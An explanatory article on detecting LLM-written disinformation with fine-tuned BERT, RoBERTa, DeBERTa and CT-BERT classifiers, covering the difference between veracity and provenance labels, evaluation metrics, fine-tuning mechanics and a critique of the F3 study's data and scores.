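# Detecting disinformation written by language models with fine-tuned BERT-family classifiers

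## What are these classifiers asked to detect?

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write it fluently and cheaply, and researchers have worked on software to detect it since at least 2019. Much of that software builds on BERT, a smaller language model that Google released in 2018, or on relatives such as RoBERTa, DeBERTa and CT-BERT (a BERT with extra training on tweets about COVID-19). These models are encoders, which process a whole text at once and turn it into numbers that a classifier can use, rather than writing text. To make a detector, researchers fine-tune an encoder, which means they continue its training on labelled examples of one task until it can sort unfamiliar texts into classes such as "real" and "fake".

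A classifier learns to predict the labels in its training data. Some datasets label texts as true or false, and others label them as written by a person or a machine. Published papers often use authorship labels while discussing whether texts are true.

### Disinformation, misinformation and "fake news"

The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that is spread to deceive or to gain money or political advantage, and that may cause public harm. The same content shared without harmful intent is misinformation. The European Digital Media Observatory, an independent body of fact-checkers and academics, compared EU rules with those of the largest online platforms in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024). It found much the same elements, plus a requirement that the falsehood be verifiable. Computer scientists tend to use looser definitions.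 Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, use "misinformation" for anything false or misleading regardless of intent, including disinformation.

Most datasets use the label "fake news", which is a poor one. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* discusses a Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who urge journalists and academics to drop the term. They think it is too crude for the variety of false content online, and they object that politicians use it to attack news organisations for unwelcome coverage. Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss mal-information, a category they add for genuine information that someone shares to do harm, such as private correspondence made public.

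Intent is harder to detect because someone who invents a story and someone who believes it and forwards it post the same words, so the text alone cannot separate disinformation from misinformation. Datasets deal with this by leaving intent out. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023; the F3 study) refers to disinformation throughout, but its human-written texts carry labels from fact-checking sources such as PolitiFact and Snopes, which judge whether claims are true. A classifier trained on these labels can learn veracity detection, which means sorting texts into true and false regardless of who wrote them or why.

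### How an LLM produces a false story

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, distinguish three ways LLMs come to produce misinformation. Hallucination can happen without bad intent, as when a user asks for a news item and the LLM, lacking current information, fills in false names, dates or quotations. In arbitrary generation, a malicious user asks the LLM to invent a falsehood, specifying at most a subject or a genre such as rumour or conspiracy theory. In controllable generation, the user supplies a text, and the LLM paraphrases it, makes its style more convincing, expands it from a sentence into an article, or changes its facts.

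Controllable generation is especially useful for testing classifiers because it yields variants that researchers can compare with a known source. Lucas and colleagues started from verified true stories and had GPT-3.5-turbo write paraphrased variants, which keep the facts and change the wording, and perturbed variants, which keep the story's structure and add falsehoods in three degrees from subtle to blatant. LLMs do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers also compared each variant automatically with its source and discarded those that did not fit, such as a "true" paraphrase whose facts had changed. The veracity label on each machine-written text therefore comes from the instruction given to the LLM and an automatic check, not from a fact-checker's review of the variant.

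Paraphrasing a text does not determine whether it is true. Chen and Shu paraphrase false passages, while Lucas and colleagues paraphrase true ones, so paraphrased texts are fake in one dataset and real in the other.

### Four kinds of text, two tasks

Once LLMs rewrite true stories as well as false ones, whether an LLM wrote a story no longer indicates whether it is true. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) therefore uses four kinds of text. The examples below are versions of one invented news item from Eastmere, a fictional town whose council has voted to close a library on Sundays.

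| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | *Human real:* "Eastmere council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to shut the Mill Road library on Sundays. It hopes to save $60,000 a year." | *Human fake:* "They voted to shut Mill Road library FOR GOOD on Tuesday and didn't tell anyone!!" |
| **Machine** | *Machine real:* "In a 7–4 vote on Tuesday, Eastmere's council approved the Sunday closure of the Mill Road library, a measure expected to save $60,000 annually." | *Machine fake:* "In a 7–4 vote on Tuesday, Eastmere's council approved the permanent closure of the Mill Road library, a measure expected to save $60,000 annually." |

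The two machine-written sentences differ by one word. A reader who has never heard of Eastmere could not tell which is true without the council's minutes, and neither could an encoder that receives only the text. The human-written fake is easy to suspect because of its capitals and exclamation marks, but many true posts have them too.

Veracity detection classifies a text as real or fake, while provenance detection classifies it as human-written or machine-written, whether or not it is true. Suppose a test set holds 100 texts of each of four kinds: human real, human fake, machine real and machine fake. A perfect provenance detector scores 400 out of 400 on provenance. If its "machine" verdicts are treated as "fake", it catches the 100 machine fakes and passes the 100 human real texts, but it misses every human fake and wrongly flags every machine real text. It therefore scores 200 out of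 400 on veracity, no better than chance. A perfect veracity detector would also score 200 on provenance if its "fake" verdicts were treated as "machine".

Many datasets do not contain all four kinds of text. If a test set holds only real texts written by humans and fake texts written by machines, the two tasks have identical labels, so a perfect detector of machine writing also gets a perfect score at detecting fake news. Authorship is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the label is meant to capture. Su and colleagues criticize much earlier work for creating this problem by treating all machine-generated news as fake, and some of their own classifiers seem to have relied on the shortcut.

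Equating machine text with fake text made more sense when few people other than propagandists had a reason to generate news automatically. Su and colleagues point out that reputable news agencies now use AI to draft or improve articles. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, make the same point about tests on human readers, where a machine paraphrase of a true story would be wrongly counted as misinformation under a plain real-or-fake question. They ask readers to rate source and authenticity separately.

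Provenance can still be useful evidence. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that shows users how likely a text is to be machine-generated, as a signal of credibility. Its developers sensibly want to separate malicious text from legitimate uses such as machine translation and grammar correction, but the gauge shows only the likelihood of machine authorship, so users have to judge for themselves whether the text is malicious.

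### When a person and a machine both write

Some texts do not fit neatly into one row of the table. The Eastmere reporter might write the story and ask an LLM to tidy the prose, or might have an LLM draft it from the minutes and then rework the draft by hand. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases by two roles, a creator who supplies the elements and the logical order, and an editor who controls the surface wording. The tidied story has a human creator and an LLM editor, while the reworked draft has an LLM creator and a human editor. Rules on academic writing often allow LLM polishing without disclosure but forbid disguising LLM text to get it past a detector, and a label of "human" or "machine" does not distinguish the two.

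Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use degrees instead:

- human-written;
- low AI involvement, where the LLM corrects or polishes sentences;
- high AI involvement, where it reorganises a human draft but keeps the facts;
- fully AI-generated, where it has only a topic or direction to work from.

They assign these labels by what the LLM was told to do, not by measuring the finished text, because they think the degree of LLM involvement is a property of the writing process that a detector's output does not directly reveal. *MixDetect* (2026) similarly treats the task for edited text as measuring how much editing took place. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that edited text is not simply halfway between purely human and purely LLM-written text.

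In the datasets above, the word "machine" covers several kinds of text. The usual machine real text is a paraphrase of a true story, which would count as high AI involvement in Zhao and colleagues' scheme because a person supplied the facts and an LLM arranged them. Machine fake texts are more mixed. In a perturbed true story the LLM adds the falsehood, while in a paraphrased rumour a person made up the falsehood and the LLM only reworded it. For most of these datasets, then, "machine-written" means that an LLM produced the final wording, and it is safest to read provenance scores that way.

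### What the scores measure

All common scores are calculated from a table of counts. For example, a veracity detector might be given 1,000 texts, of which 100 are fake. "Fake" is the positive class, the one the detector is meant to find.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake texts** | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| **Real texts** | 80 (false positives, FP) | 820 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

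Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give the standard formulas for the first four measures below.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | share of texts classified correctly | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged texts that are fake | 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of fake texts that the detector flags | 0.80 |
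| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of the two, low if either is low | 0.62 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of real texts wrongly flagged | 0.09 |

The accuracy of 0.90 sounds good until one considers a "detector" that passes every text as real. It gets all 900 real texts right and also scores 0.90, having caught nothing. Macro-F1 is the usual remedy. It computes F1 once for each class and averages the results, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. For a single class, F1 reduces to twice the number of correct texts, divided by the number the detector put in that class plus the number that belong there:

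- Fake: 2 × 80 / (160 + 100) = 0.615
- Real: 2 × 820 / (840 + 900) = 0.943
- Macro-F1: (0.615 + 0.943) / 2 = 0.78

The detector that labels every text as real has an F1 of 0 on fake texts and 0.947 on real ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing cannot get a macro-F1 above 0.5 on a large test set with two classes, so 0.5 is a reasonable baseline for reading published scores.

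Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name macro-F1 for two formulas. One averages the per-class F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then combines those averages. On the counts above, the first gives 0.78 and the second 0.79, but the gap can approach 0.5 when a classifier's errors run heavily in one direction. Opitz and Burst recommend the first and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used.

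Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, is tested on 900 fake and 900 real texts, its macro-F1 rises to 0.86. Macro-F1 scores from datasets with different proportions of fake texts are therefore not directly comparable. Precision rises more, from 0.50 to 0.90, which is why the base rate, the share of all texts examined that are fake, matters so much outside the laboratory.

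A classifier gives each text a score, and all these measures assume a fixed cut-off above which a text counts as fake. AUC, the area under the ROC curve (which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off), doesn't require choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake text scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, as *LxCIM* (2025) explains, so 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect separation. Liu and colleagues warn that AUC can make a detector look better than it is when fakes are rare, because even a low false positive rate may mean many false alarms. In the example, the false positive rate is only 0.09, yet half of the flagged texts are real. Li and colleagues therefore also report recall at the cut-off where the false positive rate is 1%.

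None of these figures shows how well a classifier does each of the two tasks unless researchers break them down by kind of text. Su and colleagues, for example, report accuracy separately for human real, human fake, machine real and machine fake text.

The choice of test texts matters as much as the choice of measure. In-distribution test data come from the same sources and period as the training data, typically because researchers shuffled one collection and set part of it aside. Out-of-distribution data come from different sources or periods. If most of the fakes in a 2020 collection concern vaccines, the word "vaccine" helps a classifier detect fakes in the held-out part of that collection, but not among the next year's election rumours. Su and colleagues train on celebrity news from GossipCop++ and use political news from PolitiFact++ as their out-of-domain test. Lucas and colleagues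 divide their data at September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. A fine-tuned encoder's training data may end at a different date.

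## How does a BERT-family model become a disinformation classifier?

The model goes through two rounds of training. In pretraining, its developers run the encoder over billions of words of unlabelled text until it captures how words go together. Another group usually does the fine-tuning, often a university team with one rented processor and a few thousand texts labelled "real" or "fake". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes both steps for the original model, and the other three encoders follow the same plan.

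The example is the human-written fake from Eastmere: "They voted to shut Mill Road library FOR GOOD on Tuesday and didn't tell anyone!!" The weights, scores and probabilities given for it below are made up.

### From words to tokens

An encoder works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, mostly common words and word fragments, so a rare name like "Eastmere" can be split into "east" and "mere". The post splits into 19 tokens, because "didn't" becomes three and each exclamation mark counts as one. BERT then adds a special classification token at the start and a separator at the end, which makes 21.

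Some evidence is lost at this step. Lucas and colleagues used the uncased version of BERT-large, which converts everything to lower case, so "FOR GOOD" and "for good" become the same input and the classifier cannot learn from the capitals. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. Researchers sometimes remove more themselves. Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, removed links, special tags and numbers before they fine-tuned BERT-base and six other models on 6,420 tweets. Removing numbers from the Eastmere story would delete the 7–4 vote and the $60,000 saving, whether those figures were true or false.

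### Attention in both directions

Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. The starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position, and one that marks which of two passages it belongs to (a single post is treated as the first passage). The vectors then pass through 12 layers in the base model and 24 in the large one. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens.

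Attention works by comparing tokens in pairs. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The score between tokens *i* and *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the vector length *d*. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values:

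weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

new vector for i = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × vⱼ

For the token "shut", the weights might be 0.30 on "library", 0.25 on "good" and 0.15 on "for", with the rest spread over the other 18 tokens. The words "for good" come after "shut" but still affect its vector, so the vector can represent a permanent closure rather than a temporary one. A GPT-type model, which writes text from left to right, can't use the words after "shut" when it computes that vector.

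How much two-way attention helps depends on the task. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT for comparison. It recognised paraphrases with 77.5% accuracy, against 86.5% for the two-way version, but the two were nearly equal at judging the sentiment of a sentence, at 92.1% and 92.6%. Sorting posts into real and fake looks more like judging sentiment, so two-way attention may matter less for a detector than BERT's reputation suggests.

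### Pretraining on masked words

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In each passage, they picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and left the last 10% unchanged. Because any token might be a target, the model has to form a useful vector for all of them.

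Suppose the mask covers "shut" in the Eastmere post. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.22 to "close", 0.19 to "save" and 0.12 to "shut", and training raises the probability of the original word. BERT's second pretraining task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

Predicting masked words well requires a model to learn grammar, word associations and some facts that recur across many documents, but not which texts are true. "They voted to save the library" and "they voted to shut the library" are equally good English, and a model trained only on this task has no basis for labeling either one as fake.

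### From a summary vector to a verdict

After the last layer, each token has a vector that reflects the whole post. The classifier uses only the vector of the special token at the front, which stands for no word and so can act as a summary. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector becomes a meaningful summary only after fine-tuning.

Researchers then add a single new layer, a grid of weights with one row for each class. For two classes and BERT-large, that comes to 2,048 new weights beside some 340 million pretrained ones. Multiplying the summary vector by the grid gives one raw score per class. Say the post gets *r* = 0.3 for "real" and *f* = −0.1 for "fake". Softmax converts the two into probabilities:

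p(fake) = exp(f) / (exp(r) + exp(f)) = 0.905 / (1.350 + 0.905) = 0.40

The new weights start out random, so at this stage 0.40 is little better than a coin toss. The post's label is "fake", and the cross-entropy loss measures how far the output is from the label. For *N* training texts, with *y* = 1 for a fake text and 0 for a real one, and *p* short for p(fake), the formula is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

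The loss for this post is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. It would have been 0.01 if the classifier had given the post a 0.99 probability of being fake, and 4.6 if it had given a probability of 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on training.

The next step is to work out, for every weight in the model, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

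new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For a weight in the "fake" row of the new layer, the gradient is (p(fake) − 1) times the matching entry of the summary vector. If p(fake) is 0.40 and that entry is 0.8, the gradient is −0.60 × 0.8 = −0.48. With a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002), a weight of 0.0200000 becomes 0.0200096. Researchers mostly use a refinement called Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a typical step is close to the learning rate. They also average the gradient over a batch of several texts before each update. One pass through all the training texts is an epoch. Training updates all the weights, including the 340 million from pretraining.

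After a few thousand steps, the same post might get *r* = −1.1 and *f* = 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags it. The loss falls as the output gets closer to the label, so the model can learn to use any feature of the text that helps, such as the double exclamation mark, the vague "they" or, in a dataset that includes LLM-generated variants, traces of machine authorship.

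### When an article does not fit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens because it has learned position vectors for only that many positions. Longer inputs also take more computation, since attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. The limit hardly matters for tweets. Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020), who introduced CT-BERT in *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, found 96 tokens enough for Twitter's 280 characters.

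An article of 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, exceeds the model's 512-token limit, which includes two special tokens. The simplest solution is truncation, which keeps the first 510 tokens of the text and discards the other 990, about two thirds of the article. This is often tolerable for news, since reporters put the main claim at the top. But suppose the only falsehood in a long Eastmere story is an invented quotation near the end, in which the mayor admits that the building will be demolished. The truncated text is entirely true but still labelled "fake". If it is in the training data, it pushes the weights towards features unrelated to the falsehood. If it is in the test data, the classifier can only get it right through style or luck.

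The alternative is to split the article into pieces of 510, 510 and 480 tokens, score each one and combine the scores. If the pieces get 0.12, 0.08 and 0.91, their average is 0.37 and the article passes. Taking the highest score would catch it but cause more false alarms. If each piece of a real article has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, an article in three pieces has a 14% chance. In training, all three pieces get the article's label, so the two that contain nothing false are labeled as disinformation. Attention also cannot link a claim in the first piece to a contradiction in the third.

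Researchers do not always report how they handled texts longer than the model's input limit. Lucas and colleagues removed texts longer than about 2,000 tokens, roughly four times BERT's limit, but did not include an input length in their list of training settings. It is therefore unclear how much of their longer articles the classifiers received. They did use Longformer, an encoder that takes 4,096 tokens, for one of their checks on the quality of the LLM-generated variants.

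Newer encoders accept longer inputs. ModernBERT, which Answer.AI, LightOn and their collaborators released in December 2024, takes up to 8,192 tokens, so a detector built on it would receive the whole 1,500-token article, including the mayor's invented quotation. It replaces BERT's table of position vectors by rotating the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. To reduce computation, it uses full attention only in every third layer, and in the others each token attends to a window of 128 tokens around it. Fine-tuning works as it does for BERT.

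### How the four models differ

The four encoders in the F3 study share the pipeline above and differ mainly in their pretraining.

| Model | Version in the F3 study | Layers | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | large, uncased | 24 | masked words and next passage, on books and Wikipedia |
| RoBERTa | large | 24 | masked words only, on ten times as much text |
| DeBERTa | version 3, base | 12 | spotting replaced words, with position kept separate |
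| CT-BERT | version 2 | 24 | BERT-large, then further training on COVID-19 tweets |

RoBERTa is BERT with a better training procedure. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was badly undertrained. They kept its architecture but used much larger batches, dropped the next-passage task and drew new random masks each time a passage came up, whereas the original BERT pipeline made ten masked copies of each passage and used each copy four times. With essentially the same books and Wikipedia text, these changes raised accuracy from 86.6% to 89.0% on a standard test of whether one sentence implies another. Increasing the text from 16 to 160 gigabytes and training for longer raised it to 90.2%, so the new procedure accounted for more of the gain than the extra text and training time. Nearly half of the larger collection is news, 63 million English articles from September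 2016 to February 2019, which seems a useful background for a model that will classify news.

DeBERTa changes the architecture. BERT adds position into each token's vector at the start, whereas He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, keep two vectors per token, one for content and one for position relative to other tokens. The attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is then the sum of three parts:

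- the content of *i* against the content of *j*;
- the content of *i* against the position of *j* relative to *i*;
- the position of *i* relative to *j* against the content of *j*.

In the Eastmere post, this lets a "for" directly before "good" count differently from a "for" ten words away. But relative position is not always enough. In the paper's example, "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns follow "new", and only their place in the sentence shows which is the subject. DeBERTa therefore also uses absolute position, but only just before it predicts the masked words. It reached 91.1% on the same sentence test after pretraining on about half as much text as RoBERTa.

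*DeBERTaV3* (2021) changes the pretraining task. A smaller helper model fills the masked places with plausible words, and the main model labels every token as original or replaced. If the helper turns "voted to shut" into "voted to save", the main model should label "save" as replaced. The new task alone improved accuracy on the sentence test by 2.5 percentage points.

This resembles provenance detection on a small scale, but the F3 results give little support to the idea that it makes DeBERTa unusually good at catching LLM-written text. RoBERTa scored higher on most of the machine-written sets. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Lucas and colleagues had only enough computing power for DeBERTa's base version and compared it with the large versions of the other models.

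CT-BERT, the encoder with extra training on tweets, comes in two versions. For version 1, Müller and colleagues collected 160 million tweets about the coronavirus and kept 22.5 million after removing retweets and near-duplicates. They replaced usernames and links with standard tokens and spelled out emoji as words. The extra training helped most on text about COVID-19. The F1 score for separating news from personal stories in COVID-19 tweets rose from 0.931 to 0.949, while the score on film reviews rose from 0.937 to 0.944. The F3 study used version 2, which the Digital Epidemiology Lab trained on 97 million tweets from 12 January to 5 July 2020, so its training data predate rumours about the vaccination campaigns that began that December.

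### Two recipes, and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning has few settings, but published studies choose them very differently. For example, the F3 study's settings differ from those in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ datasets.

- Devlin and colleagues recommend a learning rate between 2e-5 and 5e-5, two to four epochs, and batches of 16 or 32 texts.
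- Lucas and colleagues used 2e-5, one epoch and batches of 4.
- Su, Zhuo and colleagues used 1e-6 and ten epochs, settings they took over from earlier work, and gave no batch size.

A rough way to compare these is to multiply the number of updates by the learning rate, which gives the most a weight could change if every update moved it in the same direction. Per 1,000 training texts, the BERT recommendations give 0.00125 to 0.0125. The F3 recipe uses small batches and so makes many updates, 250 at a learning rate of 2e-5, which gives 0.005, well within that range. Ten epochs at 1e-6 with batches of 16 would give about 0.0006, half the bottom of the range. The classifiers in that paper still classified 82% to 88% of GossipCop++ articles correctly, so this was evidently enough to learn something.

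The F3 recipe's weakness is that it trains the model on each text only once, in very small batches. Its human-written articles from before September 2021 include 5,106 real and 1,779 fake ones. About 30% of random batches of four from that collection would contain no fake articles, and every such batch would shift the weights towards the answer "real".

With unbalanced data, the model can also reduce its loss without using the text. A classifier that gives every article a 0.5 probability of being fake has a loss of 0.69. If it gives every article a probability of 0.26, the actual share of fakes in this collection, the loss falls to 0.57. This is often the quickest improvement available early in training. If training stops there, the detector labels every article as real.

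In the F3 study, CT-BERT seems to have ended up labelling every human-written article "real". Its macro-F1 on those articles is 0.4258, exactly what that strategy would score on 5,106 real and 1,779 fake ones. Its score on the later articles, 0.3139, also matches this strategy to four decimal places. Training on tweets might have left it badly prepared for long texts, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it scored above 0.94 on machine-written articles from the same period as its training data.

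Too little training is the most likely cause, though an unlucky run is also possible. Müller and colleagues needed three to ten epochs depending on the dataset, with more for unbalanced ones, and still had occasional runs with particularly low scores. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it from several random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data, a labelled set kept apart from the training and test texts.

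Training for too long carries the opposite risk, that the model memorises its training texts. Liu, Ott and colleagues dealt with both risks by allowing up to ten epochs, stopping early based on the validation score, and reporting the median of five runs. This takes little computing time. Müller and colleagues put a single fine-tuning run at an hour or two on one graphics processor. Printing the score of an "always real" detector beside each result is a safeguard that takes even less, and it would have exposed the problem with the CT-BERT figures at once.

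## How well did four encoders score on articles and posts?

CT-BERT's failure on human-written articles was one result of a larger experiment. Lucas and colleagues tested all four encoders on articles and posts written by people and by an LLM, both from the training period and from later. On texts from the training period, the average macro-F1 was 0.95 to 0.98 on LLM-generated variants, 0.88 on human-written posts and 0.70 on human-written articles. On later texts, it fell to 0.64 on human-written posts, 0.51 on human-written articles and between 0.71 and 0.76 on LLM-written articles, but was still between 0.93 and 0.97 on LLM-written posts.

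Some of the published averages need correcting. The late LLM-written articles include only 23 true ones, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Building the dataset

The human-written texts come from three collections. CoAID holds articles and posts about COVID-19, and FakeNewsNet supplied articles about politics. Lucas and colleagues gathered the rest from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, including everything from after September 2021. They discarded duplicates, overlong texts and junk, such as security notices served in place of an article. This left 12,723 items: 7,215 articles and 5,508 posts.

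GPT-3.5-turbo then paraphrased and perturbed the true items at three levels of change, which the study calls minor, major and critical. A minor paraphrase lightly rewords the original, a major one changes its vocabulary and sentence structure, and a critical one is a new text built from its key facts. A minor perturbation alters a few details, while a critical one rewrites the whole text around new falsehoods.

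One example in the study starts from an item comparing deaths from drug overdoses and COVID-19. The minor perturbation changes "twice as many" to five times as many and adds a claim that the situation is a crime against humanity. The major one swaps the two causes of death. The critical one replaces the statistic with a vague "MORE" and adds alarming phrases. Even the minor version is hardly subtle, and a classifier might flag its tone without relying on the altered number.

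GPT-3.5-turbo produced 43,272 variants, and Lucas and colleagues ran two checks to remove those that did not match the instructions. For the logical check, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2 and LLaMA-2 voted on whether each variant followed from its source, as a paraphrase should and a perturbed version should not. This removed 3,617 variants. The factual check used AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency from 0 to 1. Paraphrases had to score at least 0.61 and perturbed texts at most 0.36, which removed another 8,707 paraphrases and 3,281 perturbed texts. The final set has 27,667 variants, a loss of 36%. The paper reports a 38% loss because it adds 8% of the whole set to 30% of what remained after the logical check.

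These cut-offs probably make the test easier than real life because they remove borderline cases, those with an AlignScore between 0.36 and 0.61. One paraphrase, which scored 0.60, was dropped because it left out a figure on share buybacks and added emojis and hashtags. A long fake article with a single altered word, like the "permanent" closure in the Eastmere example, might score too high on consistency to count as fake, so the filter may have removed some of the most subtle disinformation, which would be the hardest to detect.

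The table below counts what was left. "Early" texts date from before September 2021 and "late" texts from after it.

| Texts | Real | Fake | Share fake | Best score with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early human articles | 5,106 | 1,779 | 26% | 0.43 |
| Early human posts | 1,691 | 1,524 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Early LLM articles | 6,970 | 11,370 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Early LLM posts | 3,490 | 4,987 | 59% | 0.37 |
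| Late human articles | 151 | 179 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Late human posts | 678 | 1,615 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Late LLM articles | 23 | 163 | 88% | 0.47 |
| Late LLM posts | 269 | 395 | 59% | 0.37 |

The last column is the highest macro-F1 that a detector could get by giving every text the same label. If a share *s* of the texts has that label, the detector's precision on that class is *s* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). Its F1 on the other class is 0, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is *s* / (1 + *s*).

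The factual check affected the two classes unevenly, removing 45% of the paraphrases that reached it but only 16% of the perturbed texts. The effect also differed by subject. Among the early LLM articles, the COVID-19 stories are fairly balanced, with 6,289 real and 5,667 fake, but the political stories from FakeNewsNet include 681 real and 5,703 fake. A rule that ignored the claims and labeled every political story "fake" and every COVID-19 story "real" would score 0.65 on this collection.

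The early posts from PolitiFact and Snopes include 354 true ones, so perturbing each at three levels should give at most 1,062 variants, but 1,395 remained after filtering. GPT-3.5-turbo may have rewritten some posts more than once, or some source posts may have been dropped from the human set later.

### The question behind each score

Each test set in the F3 study contains either only human-written texts or only LLM-written ones, so every score measures how well a classifier separates real texts from fake ones, not whether it can tell if an LLM wrote them.

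Lucas and colleagues split the early texts into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, with the same balance of real and fake in each part. The test portion has about 689 human articles and 322 human posts. If the levels are equal in size, it also has roughly 610 LLM articles and 280 LLM posts at each level. They kept all the late texts for the out-of-distribution test.

The paper does not specify whether each encoder was trained once on all the texts or separately for each kind. Separate training seems more likely, because CT-BERT gave every human article the same label but scored above 0.94 on LLM articles from the same period. A single classifier could do that only by telling human articles from LLM articles and applying a different rule to each.

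The paper also does not mention keeping variants of one story together when splitting the data. A true story can yield a paraphrase labelled "real" and a perturbed version labelled "fake" at the same level. If a random split assigned them separately, the counterpart of a variant in the test set had a 70% chance of being in the training set. This could have lowered or raised the scores. A classifier that memorized only the story would tend to give the wrong answer, because the counterpart has the opposite label. But a classifier that memorized the true figures from the paraphrase could spot the altered ones in the perturbed version, which it could not do for a story absent from the training set.

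"Out-of-distribution" needs some care here as well, because the September 2021 cut-off follows GPT-3.5-turbo's training data and not the encoders'. How unfamiliar the late texts are to an encoder depends on the type of text:

- Early human articles all come from CoAID and FakeNewsNet, while late ones all come from PolitiFact and Snopes. The late test therefore changes the source as well as the date.
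- About a third of the early human posts (1,007 of 3,215) already come from PolitiFact and Snopes, so late posts are more familiar. This may be one reason that LLM-written posts held up so much better than LLM-written articles.
- GPT-3.5-turbo wrote every LLM variant, early or late. The late test includes new stories but no new generator.

### Scores on early texts

The figures are macro-F1 scores reported by Lucas and colleagues, except for the last row, which is recalculated from the eight scores above it.

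| Early texts | BERT | CT-BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 0.7799 | 0.4258 | 0.8012 | 0.8031 | 0.7025 |
| LLM articles, minor | 0.9662 | 0.9679 | 0.9843 | 0.9820 | 0.9751 |
| LLM articles, major | 0.9626 | 0.9469 | 0.9787 | 0.9747 | 0.9657 |
| LLM articles, critical | 0.9845 | 0.9821 | 0.9871 | 0.9839 | 0.9844 |
| Human posts | 0.8787 | 0.8849 | 0.8819 | 0.8695 | 0.8787 |
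| LLM posts, minor | 0.9627 | 0.9781 | 0.9877 | 0.9620 | 0.9726 |
| LLM posts, major | 0.9594 | 0.9692 | 0.9564 | 0.9599 | 0.9612 |
| LLM posts, critical | 0.9531 | 0.9060 | 0.9733 | 0.9733 | 0.9514 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.9309 | 0.8826 | 0.9438 | 0.9386 | 0.9240 |

All four encoders scored higher on LLM variants than on human-written text of the same type. The gap is about 0.08 for posts and, excluding CT-BERT, nearly 0.2 for articles. A score of 0.80 on the human-written articles still allows many mistakes. For example, a detector would score 0.80 if it caught 122 of the 178 fake articles in the test set, missing almost a third, and wrongly flagged 48 of the 511 real ones.

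Lucas and colleagues expected minor changes to be the hardest to detect and critical ones the easiest, and they wrote in their discussion that all models did worse on the minor ones. The encoder results do not fit this. On early articles, the average is 0.975 for minor changes, 0.966 for major and 0.984 for critical. On early posts, it falls from 0.973 for minor changes to 0.951 for critical ones, the opposite of what they predicted. If the classifiers were responding to how false a text is, they should catch blatant falsehoods more easily than subtle ones. The lack of this pattern is a reason to suspect that they were using other features, such as the style that goes with each type of rewriting.

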